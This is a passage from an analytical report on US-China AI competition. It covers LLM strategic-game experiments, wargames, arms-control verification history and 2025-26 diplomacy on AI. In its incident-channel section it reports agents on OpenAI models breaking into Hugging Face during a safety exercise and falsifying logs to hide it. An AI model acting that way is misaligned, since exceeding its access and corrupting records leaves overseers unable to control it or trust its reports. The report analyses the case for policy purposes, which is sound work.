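| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent raised the overall rate by 16.3 percentage points, partly because three agents have more chances to start a war than two. If every agent had been as aggressive as before and had decided independently, the average would still have risen to about 71%. The rest of the increase came mostly from Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version.

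Messages reduced simultaneous attacks but not one-sided ones. Both agents attacked at once in 27 of the 80 basic games but only 7 of the 80 games with messages, while one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. Messages seem to have reassured agents that would otherwise have attacked out of fear, but not to have stopped those willing to exploit a peaceful rival. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, to remove the fear of surprise.

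Repetition had little chance to affect play, because 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version began in the first period. An attack also ended the game, so no agent could retaliate later or forgive a mistake. The instructions ranked the four outcomes but did not specify whether payoffs would add up over the periods. If they did, a peaceful agent could expect a long series of good outcomes, as Sonnet reasoned. If only the final outcome counted, attacking was the dominant strategy, as GPT-5 sometimes argued. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect how they read an ambiguous prompt rather than how aggressive they are.

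### States, models or textbooks?

The results are weak evidence about how states behave. In the basic version of the game, the war rate was 0% with one language model and 95% with another, a bigger difference than adding a third agent or allowing messages made for any model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* warns against treating the agents as stand-ins for governments.

In the games with a known end, the models behaved much as the unravelling argument predicts, unlike people in laboratories, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. Gemini named the method, backward induction, and worked through it from period ten to period one. Because textbooks contain this argument, the results suggest that the models were partly repeating their training text. They therefore do little to confirm that governments would reason the same way.

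As evidence about the models themselves, such games are more useful. GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models failed to choose the action that was best for both players together in 39% of cases. These are the shares that did choose it in two of the games:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
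|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash played much as a purely selfish player might, usually defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating in the Stag Hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, even though defecting always gives a player the higher payoff there. They were apparently responding to something other than their own payoffs, perhaps the moral tone of the scenario. Two governments that consulted different models could get opposite advice about the same treaty. Adding a mediator or other mechanisms improved outcomes by up to 31%.

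Models can also act differently from people in the same crisis. In a Taiwan Strait exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council. The humans kept trying to raise the stakes and show that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively. GPT-5's attacks in the abstract game might lead one to expect the AI to be more aggressive than the humans, so no simple correction can turn a model's choices into predictions about officials.

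*Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes an Arctic crisis game that the institute ran with NATO defence attachés in November 2025 to test whether an AI adversary could credibly imitate a state. An AI could pass such a test by behaving as the attachés expect a rival to behave, even if their expectations are wrong.

### Wargames about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies. In 2024 its developers published lessons from 43 games, played over four years for a total of almost 200 hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. It also reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader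 from deploying transformative AI.

The second pattern agrees with the laboratory race game in which people took more risks when they were behind. It also supports the argument that a bid for a decisive strategic advantage could provoke a preventive war. But the lessons are the facilitators' observations, not results of controlled experiments.

Facilitators also influence what happens. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision shows what experienced people may do under pressure, but the higher odds of invasion reflect only what the moderator believed.

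RAND has run a larger series called Infinite Potential. Girven, one of the team, counts 52 two-hour sessions covering nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. The series has continued, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions on AI-enabled biological threats.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the AI coordination problem. Participants acted as senior American officials advising the president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help.

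Participants given the same information disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about the payoffs. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The first group treated the crisis roughly as a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock, and the second as something closer to a Stag Hunt. A model that gives "the United States" one set of payoffs omits this disagreement, whose outcome might depend on who happens to take part in the decision.

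Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players proposed incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for an attack. Besides delaying a punishment, poor information can therefore lead a government to choose a response that makes the real problem worse.

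Two Moonshots provides little evidence about whether cooperation could last, because its script predetermined that China would race. There was no Chinese team to answer an American offer, so players could recommend an understanding with China but could not find out whether China would accept or keep it.

### When one early move could settle the race

All three methods suggest that the prospect of future rounds does little to restrain players who think an early move could decide the outcome. In Han and colleagues' short race, an unsafe first round wins the whole prize. Most of the language models attacked immediately in a game that any attack would end, and some RAND participants wanted to act quickly because they believed in a first-mover advantage.

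This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers of the first two simulations made the early move decisive. None of the three tested whether a lead in AI would be permanent. Only the wargames can show that experienced people may act on the belief that a lead is permanent while still unsure whether it is true. A government that wanted to prevent a race might therefore gain from persuading its rival that a short lead would not last, as well as from inspections.

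The methods agree less about information. Evolutionary models can show that detection fails without a large enough penalty, but the developers they simulate never have to judge whether an alarm is false. The language-model games show that unenforceable messages can reduce mutual attacks, at least between copies of the same model. Only the wargames made players decide whether to believe an intelligence report or a company's claim about its own system, but they gave the rival no chance to prove its innocence.

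## What past arms control shows

In arms control, governments have had to decide how much to let a rival see so that it will believe they are complying, and they have seldom agreed on an answer. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals have freely agreed to limit their weapons even less often.

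### How inspection can endanger the inspected

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in, but that states often refuse because inspectors learn too much. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

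In their model, one state may try to arm and the other watches it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Satellites and spies provide some detection without the help of the state being watched, and an agreement that relies on them alone is a "closed deal". In an "open deal", the state that might arm raises τ by admitting inspectors, but this also improves the watching state's prospects in a war.

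The state will not try to arm if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k,

where S is what the two sides together would lose if the deal collapsed, and G is how much better off the state would be newly armed than punished. The inspected state must also be safe. If inspections make war too attractive to the watching state, no terms will satisfy both sides.

Suppose the benefits the two states share are worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. If they fought now, the watching state could expect 5 and the other 3, and the war would destroy the remaining 2. A newly armed state could expect 9. Each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. If inspections gave away no secrets, the watching state would need to detect 43% of failed attempts. But suppose satellites detect only 20%, and each further 10 percentage points require inspections that shift some of the expected value of a war to the inspecting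 state. The model's formulas then give:

| Shift in war value per extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter arming | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 100% | yes |
| 0.2 | 51% | 66% | yes |
| 0.3 | 57% | 50% | no |

In all three rows, both states would be better off with a deal. But in the last row, any inspection good enough to deter arming would also tempt the inspecting state to attack.

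Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They reason that with perfect monitoring, the watching state could respond to a breach as fast as it would have without a deal. That is doubtful for AI, because a government that had paused its own programme would start its response from further behind than if it had been racing all along. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which they acknowledge would make deals harder to sustain.

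### Battleships, aircraft and Saddam's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report a breach long before the ship was ready. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919. But Britain opposed it, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. It feared that France would then stop believing in the British guarantee it relied on against Germany.

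Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who searched his palaces would have learned how his guards worked, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. A government that refuses an AI inspection might likewise have nothing forbidden to hide.

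Better satellites could make an agreement possible without any inspections. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' nuclear forces. The proposal required inspections that neither side really wanted, and it failed. By 1972, the two governments could count missile silos by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreements. These limited launchers rather than missiles because launchers were visible to satellites. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on AI chips could similarly push developers to get more out of each chip.

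Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Much of the evidence is what officials said about inspections, and officials had other reasons to object to them. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected Moscow to refuse and look bad. Still, the theory explains why the same governments at the same conferences could limit ships but not planes, which general hostility does not explain.

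### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but had no system of inspection. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971, so the Soviet Union was already planning to break the convention when it signed in 1972. It set up most of the institutes that violated the convention after the United States had disarmed, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996).

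Neither side could see much of what the other was doing, because many Soviet laboratories belonged to nominally civilian agencies and a plant that makes vaccines can also make pathogens. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violations in reports from 1984 onward, but the decisive evidence came from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the weapons programme existed, but Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a Russian minister's statement that the work had continued until March 1992.

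The convention had no end date, and in 1972 both governments could expect to be rivals for decades. That long future did little to deter cheating because the violation stayed hidden for so long. In the running example, deterring cheating with a 14-year delay before punishment, roughly the time from 1975 to 1989, would require a yearly discount factor of about 0.988.

The threat of retaliation in kind was also weak. American officials saw little military use for biological weapons, so the United States was in something close to a Harmony game, where it would have complied whatever the Soviet Union did. It did not rebuild its own programme after the Soviet one was exposed. Congress did require Russia to commit to obeying arms control agreements in return for money to dismantle its other weapons. Leitenberg credits this linkage, along with American and British diplomatic pressure, with at least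 partly curbing Russia's biological weapons programme. But by May 1996, Western inspectors had still not entered the Russian military's biological laboratories.

It is harder to say which game the Soviet Union was playing, because the Soviet documents on the decision remain secret. It may have wanted an advantage over a disarmed rival, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the programme, probably told his colleagues that the United States had secretly moved its own work into companies and universities. If they believed him, they may have thought they were matching an American violation, as players in a Stag Hunt would. Inspections of American laboratories might have tested Smirnov's claim, so the lack of inspections could have hurt the United States as well as helping the Soviet Union cheat.

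Both superpowers later had reasons to keep verification out of the convention. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American drug industry lobbied against adding it in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would object to verification for a similar reason.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. It then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants that worked on radar and stealth aircraft.

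The final treaty allowed each side to inspect declared sites and to station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans installed a sensor at the gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. Some cheating remained possible, but in Coe and Vaynman's model an agreement needs only enough detection to make cheating unattractive.

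The treaty depended on a political change as well as the sensor. Gorbachev's government had decided that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect secrets the Americans could use. Because the technology and the politics changed together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Vaynman argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics can lead to agreements by making a government less sure of its old assumptions about that rival. A government that was 90% sure its rival would cheat may now think the odds are even, which makes a closely monitored deal worth trying. In the running example, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 30% confidence that its rival is a conditional cooperator, so a rise from 10% to 50% would be enough. Political change may therefore help governments reach an agreement even if, as the models of changing leaders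 suggest, it later makes the agreement harder to keep.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no expiry date, although either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001, when they ended as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. By then the treaty no longer allowed either government to inspect the other's equipment. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and in August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by the promise it had made after the withdrawal to refrain from deploying such missiles.

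The end of inspections doesn't fully explain why the treaty failed. Inspections covered only declared sites, so they might not have caught a new missile that came from somewhere else. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. A two-player agreement can become less valuable to its members as an outsider grows stronger, even if both comply. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same problem if a third country or an independent company caught up.

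### Détente and the Jackson-Vanik amendment

The arms control of the early 1970s was part of détente, a broader attempt to improve relations between the superpowers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, as well as to seek a stable nuclear balance. If so, we can infer little from their willingness to sign about how they viewed nuclear limits in isolation.

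President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger linked economic and security issues by offering the Soviet Union trade and credit in the hope that it would cooperate on arms and in regional conflicts. In October 1972, five months after SALT I, the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the lower tariffs that the United States normally charged.

Congress then added its own condition through the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied these tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its sponsors were responding mainly to Soviet limits on Jewish emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement that month, and Jewish emigration in 1975 was less than half its 1973 level. This was close to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, because the White House had promised something Congress would not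 deliver.

The SALT I arms limits did not collapse along with trade, as they should have if trade had been holding them together. Each side could still count the other's launchers by satellite, and SALT I prohibited interference with those satellites. This suggests that trade had served mainly to reward good relations and that the arms agreement was self-enforcing, unlike one that depends on trade penalties.

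SALT I also provides a small test of the unravelling argument. Its limits on offensive weapons were due to expire after five years, in October 1977. Both governments kept to the limits up to that date and afterwards, while they negotiated a successor, so they evidently did not regard the agreement's final year as the last round of the game.

Linkage allowed a dispute unrelated to missiles to disrupt cooperation on arms control. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the successor treaty, SALT II, and restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union. Even so, both countries broadly kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986.

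Trade can also strengthen a rival that is only pretending to cooperate. Zilinskas cites a report that Leonid Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971, "We need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology", and promised to continue a massive military build-up. Brezhnev was answering colleagues who opposed détente, so he may have exaggerated his hostility. But the secret biological programme is consistent with what he reportedly told them. Gan's model of a pause suggests that offering advanced AI chips in return for cooperation would be even riskier.

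### Counting chips or reading code

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the trade-off's severity depends on how closely inspectors must look and what other secrets they would find nearby. Checks on AI differ greatly in both respects.

Hardware checks are the least intrusive form of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a data centre, using their unique identifiers, as highly feasible within a year. It rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves, modelled on the START nuclear treaty, as similarly feasible within two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds security cameras, and satellite or infrared images to find undeclared sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters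 for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

| Check | What it could establish | What else it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | that a large data centre exists | little that a rival could not already find out | small or disguised sites |
| Counting chips and watching the gates | that the declared chips are all there | total computing power and delivery dates | undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are doing |
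| Random checks of racks | that monitoring equipment is intact | some of the hardware layout | any activity the equipment does not record |
| Inspecting code, models and training records | what developers have built and how | the developer's most valuable secrets | copies stored elsewhere |

Hardware checks reveal much less than inspections of code or models would. This difference matters more for AI than for missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) has the model itself, while one who studies a missile does not gain a missile. Intrusive inspection could therefore give the inspecting state the lead that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

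Even hardware checks reveal information of military value. A detailed map of a data centre's power supply and cooling would help an attacker disable it, and some proposals for deterring an AI race depend on the threat of such attacks. Data centres may also run military or intelligence work alongside commercial tasks. Putting the computers that an agreement covers in separate buildings would reduce this problem, since inspectors would come across fewer unrelated secrets.

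The more serious weakness of counting chips is that it measures what a country could do, not what it is doing. A count is enough to verify an agreement that limits the number of chips or bans very large clusters. An agreement that allowed large clusters but banned certain training runs would be closer to the interwar problem with aircraft, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. The INF treaty's solution was a sensor that checked for one specific thing. The AI equivalent would be a device that reported only whether a cluster had exceeded an agreed amount of training computation. Both governments would have to trust the device, and a forbidden training run, unlike a missile, has no distinctive shape to detect.

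Hardware checks also assume that advanced AI needs many chips in one place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. Tracking each chip from the factory onwards could still work, as could whistleblower programmes. But if developers could train forbidden models on thousands of consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would be much less useful. Whistleblowers might then be the best remaining source of evidence, as the defector of 1989 was for biological weapons, though a government could not count on one coming forward in time.

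### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Three treaties and a handful of negotiations are too few to estimate how likely an AI agreement is to succeed. The treaties are also a biased sample, because governments tend to sign when a weapon is easy to count, as with missile silos, or when they have little use for it, as with American biological weapons. Compliance with such treaties could make cooperation look easier than it would be for a technology that both sides badly want and can hide. Coe and Vaynman reduce this bias by including failed negotiations, but they did not select their cases at random.

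An agreement to stop new training runs before anyone has built a dangerous system would also be much easier to verify than one that requires governments to give up a system they already have. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile, and replacing it would have taken a factory. An AI model is software that can be copied, so deleting it doesn't prove that no other copy exists.

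The naval treaties could rely on spies because a battleship took years to finish, but an AI violation that takes a few months to detect might already have produced a new model. The superpowers each feared falling behind, but by the 1970s both could expect to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, so cheating on SALT I or the INF treaty was very unlikely to end the rivalry for good. These cases are therefore good evidence about monitoring and domestic politics, but weak evidence about what governments would do if they believed that one successful violation could give them a decisive strategic advantage.

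## What the United States and China did in 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments paused a trade war, began official talks on AI and argued over chips. They did not agree to limit AI development, so their dealings are better evidence of how they cooperate on trade than of whether either would keep to limits on AI.

### From the trade war to the Washington summit

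In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American controls on chip technology, according to Alaska Native News (2026). In 2025 Trump raised tariffs, China retaliated, and tariff rates reached triple digits. China also restricted exports of rare earth elements, which American manufacturers depend on.

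Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and both countries cut their tariffs sharply. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China also promised to lift its rare earth controls and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and China suspended its ban on gallium and the other minerals until 27 November 2026.

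Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028, not counting soybeans, according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. They also agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Officials had tried this once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that those talks did not continue after the change of American administration.

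When the leaders met again in Washington in September, they extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on other farm goods, according to The Business Times' *US, China agree to extend trade truce by two months* (2026). American officials also complained that rare earth deliveries were slow. Bessent wanted to see whether China would be "a bit more fulsome" in carrying out the deal over the following months.

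The United States and China each published a list of what they had agreed, and both lists include an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list.

### Chip curbs, Shenzhen and a new tariff plan

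On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule could have a large effect, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports these estimates and notes that the effect will depend on enforcement.

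China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response, saying the rule violated understandings between the leaders. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The two agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

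On 20 November, Bessent described the understanding on military AI, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails". Trump gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out. The American and Chinese accounts of the AI commitments match only in part:

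| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | written; next exchange "by November 2026" | written; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Channel for AI incidents | written | written |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | written | not on the list, which uses "AI" |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's television interview | a general call for human control of AI |
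| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks to reporters | a general call for coordination on safety |

It is unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting of officials. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to be the Trump-Xi meeting itself, where AI did come up. Earlier in November, Bessent spoke of the dialogue as already established but of exchanging methods for testing advanced models as something he expected to happen, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

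On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods as part of wider action against countries with excess manufacturing capacity. It warned that the tariff could double if trade talks collapsed, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. People familiar with the plan had said that the new tariffs would not push the overall rate above the level already agreed with China, but Beijing reserved the right to respond. Trump plans to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. No agenda for AI has been announced, and the trade truce expires less than four weeks after the summit.

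None of the AI commitments limits development, so an American or Chinese company could train a superintelligence without breaking any of them. Officials can use the dialogue to compare risks and the incident channel to warn each other. The military understanding covers how armed forces use AI.

### Do the short renewals show conditional cooperation?

In some ways, the two governments have behaved like conditional cooperators. Each made concessions that expire unless it renews them, and Bessent openly linked the short extension to China's performance.

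Expiry dates also make punishment easier. China could have retaliated against the chip rule by letting its minerals suspension expire, without announcing any new restriction. The new suspension again lasts 17 days longer than the tariff truce, so China can see whether the United States renews the truce before deciding whether to extend the suspension.

Yet neither government punished what it regarded as a breach. The United States renewed the truce despite late deliveries, and China extended the minerals suspension about a week after accusing Washington of violating the leaders' understandings. Both responses were more lenient than tit-for-tat and closer to the behavior of the laboratory participants who did not retaliate after a first defection.

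China had been less patient in December 2024, when it answered chip controls with the minerals ban. It may be more patient now because retaliating could end the truce, or because it does not hold Trump responsible for the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" and recognized that American agencies had "different practices".

The governments may also have renewed the truce simply because a trade war is expensive. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 has a discount factor of about 0.99 over two months, and cooperation in the trade game used earlier to illustrate linkage requires only 0.5. Even if the government saw a 40% chance that the truce would collapse at the next renewal whatever it did, its discount factor would be about 0.59, still above 0.5. An exploiter waiting for a better opportunity would also keep such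 a truce, so the renewals are weak evidence about either government's type.

They reveal even less about how either would behave under AI limits, where a breach could be secret and leave a permanent lead.

The two sides also disagree about what the trade truce covers. Beijing considers the chip rule a violation, while Washington treats such controls as a matter of national security. They disagree even about a published regulation, so any AI agreement between them would need to define a breach very carefully.

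### How AI and trade became entangled

The same officials negotiated trade and AI. Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng prepared the agreements on both in New York in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchange as part of the economic consultations. This made it easy to announce trade and AI results at the same summit, but no published commitment makes trade depend on restraint in AI.

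In the linkage models, the threat of losing trade deters a state from exceeding its AI limits. China's hold over minerals has had nearly the opposite effect. It gives the United States a reason not to tighten chip controls, which helps protect China's ability to develop AI.

Both governments have also tried to keep chips out of their summits. In May, Greer called export controls "not a major topic of discussion", and Trump said they had not come up, according to an account from Fudan University. In November, Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, nor did China in its account of the meeting. Zhao Minghao, also of Fudan, thinks Beijing is separating the chip dispute from the truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

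This separation has been useful so far, because the chip rule did not end the AI talks. But it would leave an AI agreement without trade penalties to enforce it. Threatening to withhold chips would probably not be a good substitute. The most advanced American chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

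Trump has suggested that Washington might allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. Those sales would give China more to lose, though in Gan's model of a pause they would also help China catch up in secret.

### What the incident channel could reveal

An incident channel addresses the problem that a government may see an intrusion without knowing who or what caused it. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done. If such agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might suspect an American attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a misunderstanding like this can start a lasting conflict.

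A warning would help only if the other side believed it. Suppose China initially thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely. An American assurance that it was an accident would leave that probability at 50%, since an attacker would give the same assurance. Suppose the United States also provides technical records. If it could always provide them after an accident but could forge them only one time in five after an attack, the probability of an accident would rise to 83%. One difficulty, as the Hugging Face case shows, is that the agents themselves may have corrupted the records.

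Each government also has to find out about an incident before it can report it. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The September announcement left open which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

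Even a channel that worked perfectly would carry news only of what had gone wrong. China would not learn from it how capable an unreleased American model was, nor would the United States learn whether a Chinese laboratory had stopped a training run. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped can lead firms to stop, but no existing arrangement between Washington and Beijing provides such news.

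The military understanding would be at least as hard to monitor. It appears in no written statement from the Shenzhen meeting, according to VOA. An outside observer could rarely tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations, and that China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents. Each side might prefer that both keep humans in charge but fear being slower than the other.

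In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That narrower promise took much longer to negotiate, more than a year according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

### Promises that depend on two men

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and his administration is already divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent wants tighter limits. Beijing may struggle to tell whether Trump wanted a new restriction or an official won an internal argument. Blaming officials has helped Beijing stay patient, but Washington could exploit that patience by presenting a deliberate policy as a bureaucratic accident.

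The new Congress, which meets in January, could reduce what any American president can offer. Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter controls on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If Congress wrote these controls into law, Trump could no longer trade them away, much as the Jackson-Vanik amendment limited what Nixon's détente policy could deliver. Some Democrats also want to restrict American AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a law would be much stronger evidence of American restraint than a president's remark, since a later president could not simply drop it.

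Xi has his own reason to avoid a crisis. The Communist Party will hold a leadership congress in 2027, where observers widely expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still removing senior officials. Stable relations with Washington would let him concentrate on domestic politics. But a conditional cooperator and an exploiter would both want calm before the congress, so China's patience in November 2026 is weak evidence of which type it is. Its conduct after the congress should be more informative.

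### A Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock?

The most hopeful reading is that the two governments are in a Stag Hunt with very little trust, and that chip controls are insurance in case the other side keeps racing. Both leaders have talked about keeping AI under human control, and Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China, said that the technology "may be too super". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. If each government had to be 90% confident of the other's restraint before holding back itself, as in one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, both could want mutual restraint and still behave as they have.

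The record fits a Prisoner's Dilemma with cheap talk just as well. A government can talk about safety without giving anything up, and doing so may make its rival less careful. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence on the same trip on which he agreed to joint guardrails. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that Beijing wants to extend the truce to gain time and hold off new tariffs and export controls.

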